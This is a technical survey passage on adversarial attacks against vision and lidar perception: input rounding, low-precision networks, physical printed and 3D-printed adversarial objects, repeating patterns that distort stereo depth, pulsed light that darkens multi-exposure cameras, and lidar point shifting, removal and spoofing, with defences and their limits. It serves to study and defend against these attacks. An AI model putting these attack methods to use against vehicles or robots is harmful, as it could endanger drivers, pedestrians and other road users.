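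Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the distribution of pixel values. An attacker can change the rounded picture only by pushing a pixel across a threshold. In images of handwritten digits, nearly every pixel is almost black or almost white, far from the threshold in the middle. Only about 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit can be pushed across. Rounding to two levels raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy on digits from 0% to 75% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

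Because so few pixels can change after rounding, the protection can sometimes be proved. For each digit, Chen and colleagues listed every rounded image that a perturbation could produce and ran the network on all of them. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, this guaranteed the right answer for 96.4% of the test digits. At 0.2, the guarantee covered only 25%, mostly because the lists had become too long to check.

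They also proved a more general result for an idealised case where every pixel is a slightly disturbed copy of one of a few well-separated colours. If a network tolerates shifts of size $\nu$ in those colours, rounding the pixels to a learned palette makes it tolerate, with high probability, any attack of size up to $5\nu$.

Photographs don't have such gaps. Chen and colleagues plotted the colours of the CIFAR-10 training images and found a continuous cloud, densest along the greys, rather than separate clusters. Widely spaced palette colours therefore lose detail that the classifier needs, while closely spaced ones leave many pixels near a rounding threshold. With 300 colours, an attacker could produce around $10^{684}$ different rounded versions of a typical CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network misclassifies some inputs very close to most images, so it will almost certainly get some of these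 versions wrong.

Even small greyscale pictures can lack the gaps between pixel values. On pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits, rounding pixels to two levels cut an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 91% to 77% and made an adversarially trained network less robust.

### Rounding inside the network

A low-precision network can round its weights, its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next), or both. Rounding the weights happens once, before deployment, and produces a slightly different network that responds to every input as smoothly as any other. Rounding the activations happens again for every image, so it can alter a perturbation directly.

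Suppose a layer rounds its activations to whole numbers and one of them is 2.3. A perturbation that raises it to 2.4 disappears, since both values round to 2, but one that raises it to 2.6 makes it round to 3, so a change of 0.3 becomes a change of 1.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) passed 128 CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions through the first layer of a network, and compared the two sets of activations with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets closer together when the attack moved pixels by small amounts, but pushed them further apart when it moved pixels by more than about three steps. The perturbation also grew relative to the signal as it passed from layer to layer, which Lin and colleagues call error amplification. A perturbation that was small enough at first for rounding to help could therefore become too large in later layers.

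A perturbation can grow by at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most it can stretch the difference between two inputs. If each of 20 layers stretches a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, the perturbation grows by a factor of $1.2^{20}\approx 38$. Errors from rounded weights can grow in the same way. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) therefore scores each layer by the largest change that rounding its weights can make to the layer's output for an input of length 1. A designer can calculate this score without test images.

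Lin and colleagues' remedy, defensive quantisation, adds a penalty during training that keeps each layer's stretching close to 1. They compared it with ordinary low-precision training under the fast gradient sign method at eight steps, rounding only the activations:

| Activation bits | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Ordinary training, under attack | Defensive quantisation, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
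| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

At 5 bits, clean accuracy had hardly changed, but the network made many more errors under attack. The last column appears to show strong protection, but only against a one-step attack. Under projected gradient descent at the same budget, accuracy was 1% for the full-precision network and 4% for the defensively quantised one. Perturbations transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 50%, compared with 64% before, although Lin and colleagues describe the black-box gains as consistent. The method was more useful when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under projected gradient descent from 44% to 50%.

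### Robust, or only hard to search?

Rounding activations masks the gradient, as rounding inputs does. Developers who train low-precision networks get around this by computing gradients as if rounding returned its input unchanged, and an attacker can do the same.

Lin and colleagues found masked gradients in a defence by Rakin and colleagues, which applies the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, to activations before rounding them to 2 bits. After adversarial training, a network with this defence kept 71% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 51% for a full-precision network. Under black-box attack it kept only 62%, while the full-precision network kept 66%. The apparent gain disappeared when Lin and colleagues replaced the hyperbolic tangent with a ReLU capped at 6.

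Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested the question more widely, on networks of 1 to 4 bits intended for small devices. These are their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Full precision | 4-bit weights only | 4-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
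| Fast gradient sign method | 12% | 19% | 18% | 66% |
| The same method in many small steps | 7% | 8% | 6% | 66% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 3% | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| ZOO, without gradients | 0% | 0% | 73% | 56% |
| SPSA, without gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Testing with ZOO alone would suggest that the fully rounded 4-bit network resists attack on 73% of images, but SPSA broke it on every image tried. Both attacks estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time by a tiny amount, which usually leaves all the rounded activations unchanged but occasionally makes one jump, so the estimated slope is either zero or enormous. SPSA is less affected by these flat stretches and jumps. ZOO did not have this problem when only the weights were rounded, which fits this explanation.

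The 1-bit network was somewhat more resistant. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations about a third larger than it did against the full-precision network, but the 1-bit network's accuracy on unperturbed inputs was 79%, compared with 89% at full precision.

Perturbations transferred poorly between networks of different precision, so Bernhard and colleagues tried having five such networks vote as a defence. Requiring four to agree made 60% of the Carlini and Wagner examples computed on the full-precision network harmless, but it left 13% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images without an answer. They concede that the vote is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the models.

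### Deploying an 8-bit or 4-bit model

A trained 32-bit model and a copy rounded to 8 bits will probably fail on the same inputs. *AERIAL* (2026) tested this on networks that decode brain-wave recordings, not images. In one network, robust accuracy was 22.8% at 32 bits and about 22.5% at 8 bits, and attacks computed on either version worked almost as well on the other. The gradients of the two versions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Bernhard and colleagues had found gradients almost at right angles, probably because Bernhard's team trained a separate network for each precision and went down to far fewer bits. If the *AERIAL* result carries over to images, an attacker who can download the 32-bit original of a perception model doesn't need access to the 8-bit copy on the device to attack it.

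Some measurements favour low precision. According to *Breaking TinyML* (2026), Costa and colleagues found that 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision versions. But those attacks used only the models' outputs, and ZOO's failure on rounded activations shows that such a result may be weak evidence of robustness. *Breaking TinyML* also argues that the tests ignored weaknesses specific to the hardware. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) reports that strong attacks still succeed on low-precision networks but need larger distortions. That could reflect real robustness, but it would also be expected if rounding makes the attack's search stop early.

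At 4 bits, good clean accuracy does not show that a model is as robust as the original. Lin and colleagues' 4-bit network lost one point of accuracy on clean inputs but 20 points under a one-step attack. Bernhard and colleagues' 4-bit network did slightly better than full precision under the same type of attack, so a designer can't predict from the number of bits whether robustness will rise or fall. Accuracy can also drop without an attack. *Recti-Q* (2026) rounded the weights of vision models for robots to 4 bits and found that they still performed well on standard tests, but in the worst case one model lost 4 points of accuracy on sketches, a style of picture outside its training data.

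The designer therefore has to test the rounded model, preferably as it runs on the device. *AERIAL* found that a simulated 8-bit network and the real one running on a small Nvidia computer agreed on about 97% of unaltered inputs and 98% of attacked ones. The test should include at least one attack that computes gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged, and one that needs no gradient and changes many pixel values at once.

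## Changes that enter a camera before digitisation

The light reaching a camera can change by any amount, but the camera rounds the resulting voltages to whole steps. A rise smaller than one step still shows in the average of many pixels, provided the fractional parts of their voltages are evenly spread. For example, a rise of 0.1 steps raises about one value in ten by a full step, or about 15,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

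In the earlier example of a linear classifier, saving the picture rounded away an attack of 0.4 steps per value and returned the score to +2. If the same pattern reaches the sensor as slightly lighter and darker spots, about 60,000 values move a whole step in the damaging direction and the score falls to about −0.4. Which pixels cross a rounding threshold is random, but this randomness changes the score by only about 0.01. Bonnet and colleagues called checking that an image contains only whole pixel values the simplest defence against most published attacks. The check does not help here because the camera has already rounded the values.

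### Noise as dither

Audio and image engineers sometimes add noise, called dither, to a signal before rounding it, so that the average of many rounded values tracks changes smaller than one rounding step. In a camera, sensor noise already acts as dither because it arises in the charge and the voltage (Zhu, 2025, *Noise and Dynamic Range*), before the signal reaches the converter.

How much noise is enough can be calculated. Take a pixel with a noise-free voltage of $v$ steps and bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ steps. When $v$ rises slightly, the average recorded value rises by that amount multiplied by about

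$$1-2e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi v)$$

provided $\sigma$ is at least a quarter of a step or so. At $\sigma=0.5$ this factor stays between 0.986 and 1.014, so the change gets through almost intact. Kasson (2015) and a reader of Kasson's photography blog reached the same figure by experiment: noise of half a step was enough to remove the visible bands from a smooth gradient.

The 12-bit pixel in the first section had noise of 10 steps, far more than it needs for dither. The margin is smaller in the final 8-bit picture. Near white, the same pixel's noise would be about 20 raw steps, and one 8-bit step covers about 36 raw steps, so the noise would be about 0.56 of an 8-bit step. Noise reduction removes some of that before the last rounding, so a smooth bright area such as a clear sky may have too little noise left for dither.

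The argument fails entirely for clipped pixels, because a pixel already at 255 cannot record more light and one at 0 cannot record less. It is also unreliable in flat dark regions, where pixels collect few electrons, so there is little shot noise, and neighbouring pixels have nearly the same voltage. If those voltages are all at 3.2 steps, a rise of 0.1 steps changes none of the recorded values, but if they are all at 3.45, the same rise changes every value by a full step, ten times the change in the light.

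### Printing and photographing an attack

Rounding is therefore a minor obstacle for someone who alters the scene instead of the file. Most of the damage to a fine pattern happens before rounding. Printers reproduce colours inexactly, lens blur mixes neighbouring points, and each pixel covers a larger patch of the object as distance increases. Suppose a printed pattern makes each small cell 8 steps lighter or darker, seemingly at random. A camera pixel that covers 10 × 10 cells records their average, typically a change of 0.8 steps. Dither lets a 0.8-step change survive rounding, but its sign at each pixel depends on the sum of a hundred cells and may not match the sign of the network's gradient. A pattern made of patches several pixels wide would keep nearly all of its 8-step change.

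Changing the exposure does less harm to the pattern, because halving the exposure halves the brightness of the scene and the pattern together. The pattern disappears only where pixel values clip or where it is too faint to distinguish from the noise.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested the whole chain. They computed perturbations for Inception v3, printed the pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the results. Nothing in the attacks allowed for the camera. The table gives the share of successful attacks that this process undid, meaning that the network classified the photographed version correctly:

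| Largest change, in steps | Fast gradient sign method | Same method in many small steps | Many small steps towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13% | 40% | 72% |
| 8 | 33% | 52% | 86% |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 90% |
| 2 | 61% | 72% | 82% |

Many two-step perturbations survived being photographed, but the survival figures overstate the attack's effect because photographing a page also causes errors on unaltered pictures. At two steps, the network classified 54.5% of the photographed fast-gradient-sign pictures correctly, compared with 65.7% of the photographed originals. At 16 steps the gap was much wider, at 36.4% compared with 79.8%. Each setting used only about 100 pictures and a single phone model, and phone cameras differ even without an attack.

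The one-step attack, the crudest, survived the camera best. Kurakin and colleagues think many-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. When they kept only pictures that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the camera undid fewer of the one-step attacks but more of the many-step ones. The many-step result is somewhat unexpected, because Carlini and Wagner had raised their confidence margin to make perturbations work on other networks. Apparently a many-step search can raise the network's confidence using details that depend on the exact pixel values.

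They also simulated the camera's effects one at a time, at 16 steps. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted attacks and fewer than 20% of the targeted ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the attacks made with many-step methods.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For a many-step attack on a detector, the share undone rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. For a one-step attack on a traffic-sign classifier, it fell from 70% to 22%, probably because the pattern was coarser and showed up better from farther away. However, the detector found only 28% of even the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues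 concluded that a car approaching an altered sign would read most frames correctly, and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

### One pattern for many views

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the camera inside the search. Let $t$ be one random way of viewing the pattern $x'$, with its own angle, distance, lighting, noise and printing error. Their method looks for the pattern that maximises

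$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the chosen wrong label, $x$ the original and $d$ a measure of visible difference. Each step of the search samples a batch of views and follows their average gradient. A detail that helps in one view and hurts in the next averages out, which leaves the features that work in most of them.

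In one experiment, a 3D-printed turtle carried a pattern meant to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle in 82, as some other wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It classified a baseball with a pattern meant to make it look like an espresso to the network as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. Without the patterns, it classified both objects correctly every time.

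Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. In their simulations, the average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times greater for solid objects seen from all sides than for flat pictures that were only rotated, shifted, rescaled, relit or made noisier. An attacker in the street also controls only the surface of one object, not the rest of the image. Physical attacks therefore mostly use visible patches, stickers and textures. These changes are small only in the loose sense that they cover a small part of the scene or mean nothing to a person, but they alter pixel values by many digitisation steps.

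### Depth from two cameras

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras side by side. It estimates distance from the disparity $d$, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two pictures:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $B$ the gap between the cameras. With $f$ = 1,000 pixels and $B$ = 0.12 metres, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 6 pixels. If the software measures 7 pixels instead, it calculates a distance of about 17 metres, and if it measures 5 it calculates 24. The distance error per pixel is roughly $Z^2/(fB)$, so it grows with the square of the distance, from 0.2 metres for an object 5 metres away to 13 metres for one 40 metres away.

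A simple matching program finds the disparity by sliding a small window of the left picture along the same row of the right picture and keeping the shift at which the brightness values differ least. Regular patterns make this ambiguous. Fence slats 6 cm apart at 20 metres appear 3 pixels apart, so shifts of 3, 6 and 9 pixels, which correspond to distances of 40, 20 and 13 metres, all fit about equally well. Small differences in the recorded values then determine which shift the program keeps. The slats seldom line up with whole pixels, so the two cameras sample their edges at slightly different points. Calibration, which warps both pictures until their rows line up, alters the values a little more.

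Repetitive patterns remain ambiguous for learned stereo models. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) describes them as a case where several matches can fit both pictures equally well, but most models must return a single distance. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) also lists such patterns among the remaining difficulties.

In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can exploit this with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning at all. They trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, and report fine control over the distance that the system assigns to a real obstacle. It affected everything they tested:

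- two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM
- three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo with lidar
- two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435

The largest errors on the ZED2 made obstacles appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework, and in simulation the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the pattern was on the back of a vehicle, and part of that vehicle appeared closer than it was. An obstacle that appears too far away would instead delay braking.

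Earlier attacks on stereo depth estimation were hard to reproduce with physical objects. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, point out that many of them alter the left and right images separately, which can't be done by painting an object that both cameras see. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that textures optimised on a computer and simply repeated across a patch worked poorly as physical objects, so they optimised the intervals in the pattern. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, produced wrong depths with physical textures by rendering them in the position and orientation that each camera would record.

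Sara Rampazzi, who led the 2026 study, told the University of Florida that the errors can also happen without an attacker, and a striped fence may be enough to cause them. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences were ineffective. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching to detect and suppress the false depths. These scores seem the right thing to use, because a near-tie between several shifts is itself a sign that the depth may be wrong.

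### Light that changes between exposures

Many cameras build each frame from several exposures of different lengths, because a long one captures shadows and a short one keeps bright areas from clipping. The camera divides each exposure's pixel value $I_j$ by its duration $\Delta t_j$ to estimate the brightness of the scene, then takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{E}=\frac{\sum_j w_j I_j/\Delta t_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

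This works only if the light stays constant throughout. Ordinary LED lamps are known to disrupt it because they flicker. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted it deliberately with pulsed light that fell unevenly across the exposures.

A pulse of light can make the picture darker. Suppose three equally weighted exposures all give a brightness of 10, and a pulse raises one of them to 70. The average rises to 30, and the tone curve may then compress the picture as if the whole scene were brighter, which leaves most of it too dark. If the pulse saturates that exposure instead, the camera may discard it, leaving only exposures too short to show the shadows.

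The attack darkened the image most clearly on a Wyze security camera. On a scale from 0 to 255, the median brightness of the dark test scene was 11. It rose to 68 under steady light and 82 under irregular flashes, but fell to 9 under the attack. The camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty trials with steady light or irregular flashes. Compared with steady light, the attack made half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames at least 80% darker and nearly all the others at least three times as bright. Images from other cameras mostly became brighter or lost contrast in places.

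It is less clear how much of this is due to combining exposures. As a control, Domeke and colleagues included a camera that takes single exposures, and 27% of its frames also lost at least half their brightness compared with steady light. Only 1% lost 80% or more, so the near-black frames are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. The effect also depends on darkness. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8% even under the conditions most favourable to the effect.

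They then tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software, in a parked car. The part of the image showing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 91%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the attack it showed neither. The researchers could not observe the software's internal state, so the test does not establish that it failed to detect an object or would have steered wrongly. The pulses do not affect radar or lidar, although lidar signals can be disrupted in other ways.

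As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compared each exposure with its expected brightness and dropped any that deviated too far before combining the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, this method detected every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones, and the median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. However, the tests corrupted only the longest exposure, and the prototype took about 109 milliseconds per frame, more than three times the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second.

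## Lidar: moved, added and missing points

The points in a lidar sweep vary in number and position from one sweep to the next, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Most lidar detectors therefore begin by assigning the points to grid cells, which rounds positions that the sensor has already rounded to millimetres.

### From points to boxes

The detector divides space into cells and assigns each point to one. Some detectors use small boxes called voxels, which measure 5 × 5 × 10 cm in the standard version of SECOND (2018). Others use vertical columns called pillars, which are 16 cm wide and 4 metres tall in PointPillars (2019).

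Next, the detector pools the points in each cell into a single list of numbers. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, note that most voxel detectors simply average the coordinates:

$$f_V=\frac{1}{N_V}\sum_{p_i\in V}p_i$$

where $N_V$ is the number of points $p_i$ in voxel $V$. PointPillars instead passes several measurements of each point through a small network. They include the point's distance from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the points in it.

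Convolution layers then combine each cell with its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. Voxel detectors usually skip empty cells to save time, while pillar detectors treat the grid as an image seen from above. The last layers produce the boxes. In CenterPoint (2021), they compute a map whose peaks mark the likely centres of objects, and estimate a size, direction and velocity for each peak. A few detectors, such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD, process the points directly, without a grid.

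### Two millimetres across a border

Suppose the cells are 0.1 m wide. Dividing a point's x coordinate by 0.1 and rounding down gives its cell number, so a point at 12.399 m is in cell 123. If it moves 2 mm farther away, which is two range steps of the Ouster sensor described earlier, it lands in cell 124. In this invented example, cell 123 starts with ten points and cell 124 with none:

| Change | Cell 123 | Cell 124 |
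|---|---|---|
| None | ten points, average 12.3500 m | empty |
| A point in the middle of the cell moves 2 mm | ten points, average 12.3502 m | empty |
| The point at 12.399 m moves 2 mm | nine points, average 12.3446 m | one point, 12.4010 m |

Pooling shrinks the first shift to a tenth of its size. The second shift moves the average by more than 5 mm and fills a cell that was empty, so the convolution layers compute an output at a location they would have skipped.

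If points lie evenly within their 10 cm cells, a 2 mm shift along one axis carries one point in 50 across a border, or about 2,000 points in a sweep of 100,000. Each of these points moves 10 cm on the grid and the rest don't move, so the average movement is still 2 mm. The same happened to pixel values rounded to 16 levels. A voxel detector loses less detail than rounding each point to the grid would, because it stores averages that are more precise than the grid.

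Pooling protects mainly against random errors. If ten points in a cell have independent errors of 1 cm, their average is off by about 3 mm, but if an attacker moves all ten by 1 cm in the same direction, the average also moves by 1 cm.

In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) found a similar difference when they tested six detectors without using gradients. All six withstood shifts of randomly chosen points in random directions, but none was robust when the randomly chosen points all moved towards the centre of the object.

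### Centimetres per point, or a share of the sweep

An attacker can shift points, remove them or add new ones, and a "small" change means something different in each case.

For shifted points, the budget is the greatest distance any one point may move. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested budgets from 0.5 to 10 cm but no higher, because larger shifts deform objects unrealistically. The smaller budgets are within the measurement noise of Ouster's sensor.

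The budget for removed points was 0.1% to 2% of the whole sweep, which can still be enough to erase an object completely. Two per cent of a 100,000-point sweep is 2,000 points, and some labelled objects in the driving data published by Waymo, a robotaxi company, have only one to five points.

At most 164 points could be added to each sweep from KITTI, an older driving dataset, and at most 500 to each of Waymo's denser sweeps. Each new point started at a sensitive location and could move up to a set distance from there, which ranged from 5 cm to 1 metre depending on the test.

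Zhang, Hou and Yuan used the gradient to choose the changes. The table gives the share of its normal score that each detector kept on KITTI, where the score is average precision averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists:

| Detector | Input | Points shifted up to 10 cm | 2% of points removed | 164 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 71% | 68% | 86% |
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 80% | 65% | 91% |
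| Part-A² | voxels | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| PDV | voxels | 62% | 48% | 64% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7% | 65% | 90% |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 50% | 63% | 91% |
| 3DSSD | points | 19% | 58% | 68% |
| PointRCNN | points | 14% | 68% | 73% |

PDV was the most accurate of the eight detectors on unaltered data but the most sensitive to added and removed points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suspect it is so sensitive because it uses the number of points in each candidate box to calculate its confidence.

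Letting the added points move farther did not always strengthen the attack, probably because they ended up away from the places that mattered. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) also found that location matters. It maps which regions of space contribute most to a detector's output, then perturbs only those. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, fell by more than 15 percentage points, although the attack perturbed 25% to 50% fewer regions than an earlier method that ignored their importance.

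### Gradients that point the wrong way

The high figures for voxel detectors in the table are partly an artefact of the attack. Sorting points into voxels, like other rounding, leaves no usable gradient, so the attack can follow only the gradient of the averages inside the voxels. That gradient is the same for every point in a voxel, so the attack moves them all in the same way.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested this on SECOND. When they altered the averages but kept every point in its original voxel, the detector retained over 98% of its score with shifts of up to 10 cm. When they assigned the shifted points to voxels by their new positions, as a real system would, SECOND reached 103% of its normal score at 7 cm. They then reversed every shift, so that the points moved in the direction that should have helped the detector according to the gradient. The score fell to 86% of normal at 7 cm and 71%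 at 10 cm.

The effect disappeared with larger voxels, 20 cm wide, because fewer points leave their cell. At that size, the ordinary attack lowered the score to 90% and the reversed attack did not lower it. The 71% in the table comes from the reversed attack, which works better with the smaller voxels but has no clear justification as a search for the worst case.

Perturbations computed on other networks were more damaging. Those made for PointRCNN, which has no grid, lowered SECOND to 50% of its original score, and those made for a network that labels individual points lowered it to 42%. SECOND therefore keeps at most 42% of its score under the worst 10 cm shifts. It may keep much less, because a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack is one of the signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed.

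The same sign appears in a test of LENet, a segmentation model that arranges the lidar points as an image with one row per beam. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) measured how well LENet's predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Projected gradient descent lowered this score from 64.7 to 38.3, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 19.5 with the same L-infinity budget. The gradient attack took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the budget, so a value could reach the limit only if its gradient never changed sign. Larger steps might have narrowed the gap.

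Simple defences also offered limited protection. Rotating the whole point cloud by 22.5° before detection raised PointPillars from 7% to 60% of its normal score under attack, because the perturbation no longer fitted the grid. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan computed the attack on the rotated points, the score fell to 8% of normal. Rounding the coordinates to whole centimetres, the lidar counterpart of reducing an image's bit depth, raised the average over the eight detectors only from 47% to 48%, even though the attack did not account for the rounding. This is unsurprising, since the attack could move points by ten centimetres.

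### Voxels or pillars?

PointPillars did far worse than the voxel detectors when points moved. The width of its pillars was not the reason. Zhang, Hou and Yuan varied it from 8 to 20 cm, and the detector never kept more than 8% of its score at 10 cm. What mattered was the list of measurements for each point:

| Measurements given to PointPillars | Score kept at 5 cm | Score kept at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
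| Coordinates and reflected intensity | 84% | 64% |
| The same, plus distance from the average point in the pillar | 50% | 25% |
| The same, plus distance from the pillar's centre | 37% | 12% |
| All of them | 33% | 7% |

One likely explanation is that a shift of 5 cm, though tiny compared with a coordinate of 30 metres, is as large as many of the distances within a pillar. A network that uses those distances has to respond to differences of a few centimetres, which an attacker can produce.

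Gkillas and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and got nearly the same result. With shifts of up to 10 cm on KITTI, SECOND kept 65% of its score and PointPillars kept 11%. In simulated traffic, SECOND kept 73% and PointPillars kept 3%.

A comparison from July 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. It covered two voxel detectors and two pillar detectors on data from Waymo and from nuScenes, a collection recorded with a coarser lidar. The attacks were two ways of shifting points, one of adding them, one of removing them, and a black-box search. The main shifting attack reduced average precision for cars by these amounts, relative to the normal score:

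| Detector | Cells | Loss on nuScenes | Loss on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2021) | voxels | 65.5% | 91.0% |
| FocalFormer3D (2023) | voxels | 38.9% | 88.5% |
| PillarNeSt (2025) | pillars | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| PointPillars (2019) | pillars | 10.0% | 9.4% |

PointPillars lost about a tenth of its score here and about nine tenths in the KITTI tests. The two sets of tests used different data, comparison detectors and attack settings, and the reversed gradients on SECOND show how much can depend on the settings alone. A detector may rank higher in such a test because the attack works better against the other detectors. Neither ranking is therefore good evidence that voxels or pillars are safer in general.

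Adding points affected the pillar detectors more than FocalFormer3D. On nuScenes, it reduced the score for cars by 85% for PointPillars and 32% for PillarNeSt, compared with 8% for FocalFormer3D. Each pillar combines all the points in a 4-metre column into one summary, so a few extra points anywhere in the column can change that summary. Pedestrians and cyclists fill only a few pillars, so their detection is easier to disrupt.

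The comparison's figures give only mixed support to its further conclusion that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. Under shifted points, FocalFormer3D lost less accuracy than the older CenterPoint on nuScenes and almost as much on Waymo. PillarNeSt lost twice as much as the older PointPillars under shifted points but far less under added ones. The comparison includes only one old and one new detector of each type, so it cannot separate the effect of age from that of design. The results do show that higher accuracy on normal data has not brought reliable protection.

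Besides average precision, the comparison measured how many objects each attack made the detector lose, counting an object as lost once its confidence fell below 0.15. Planning software often accepts boxes down to about that level, so a drop to 0.18 would not yet matter. The main point-shifting attack made the detector lose 70% of objects on average, while adding points and removing points each made it lose about half. Most of the errors were missed objects rather than false detections. When a detector still found an object, the estimate most likely to be wrong was the direction of its box, which planning software uses to predict where a vehicle will go.

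Most attacks worked less well on nearby objects, which return more points, but shifting points worked as well within 20 metres as at 35 to 50 metres. It is also unclear whether a denser sensor makes detectors more robust. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found detectors more robust on Waymo's dense sweeps than on KITTI; PDV, for example, kept 84% of its score on Waymo and 62% on KITTI. However, CenterPoint lost more on Waymo than on the sparser nuScenes data.

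The black-box search was LiDAttack, and its results vary widely. In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) add a few points within 0.2 metres of an object and improve their positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. They report success rates of up to 90%. Gkillas and colleagues used a version with 20 added points and up to 1,000 queries per object, which lowered SECOND's average precision from 70.4 to 52.5. In the July comparison, the losses were mostly below 2.6%. The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the other two results, because a success rate counts attacked objects while average precision covers the whole scene. The gap between those two results suggests that the attack depends heavily on how testers set it up.

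### Fake vehicles and hidden ones

All these attacks change a recorded point cloud, and most of them need the detector's gradient. Spoofing instead makes the lidar record false echoes or miss real ones, and the attacker needs no access to the detector. The change to individual points is large, since they may appear or vanish, but only a small part of the sweep is affected.

The first attacks added a few points to the lidar data. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues, Cao and colleagues were the first to make a detector report a vehicle that did not exist. In 2020, Sun and colleagues did the same by adding about 140 points. They had noticed that distant or half-hidden vehicles return very few points, so a detector has to classify sparse patterns as vehicles. They copied such patterns and placed them close to the car, where a real vehicle would return many more points.

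Researchers then turned to hiding real objects. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) reports how the damage grows with the number of points an attacker can affect. For objects of moderate difficulty, PointRCNN's average precision fell as follows:

| Attack budget | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| 10 points | 65.1 | 43.0 | 39.0 |
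| 60 points | 48.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 |
| 200 points | 31.1 | 19.0 | 9.4 |

Ten points lowered PointRCNN's score for cyclists by almost a third. A second detector, Point-GNN, kept nearly all of its cyclist score at ten points but did worse than PointRCNN at 150.

Points can also shift without interference with the laser. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres during a 0.1-second sweep, so software uses the car's estimated path to put all the points into one frame of reference. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* shows that small errors in this path can make a detector miss objects or put them in the wrong place.

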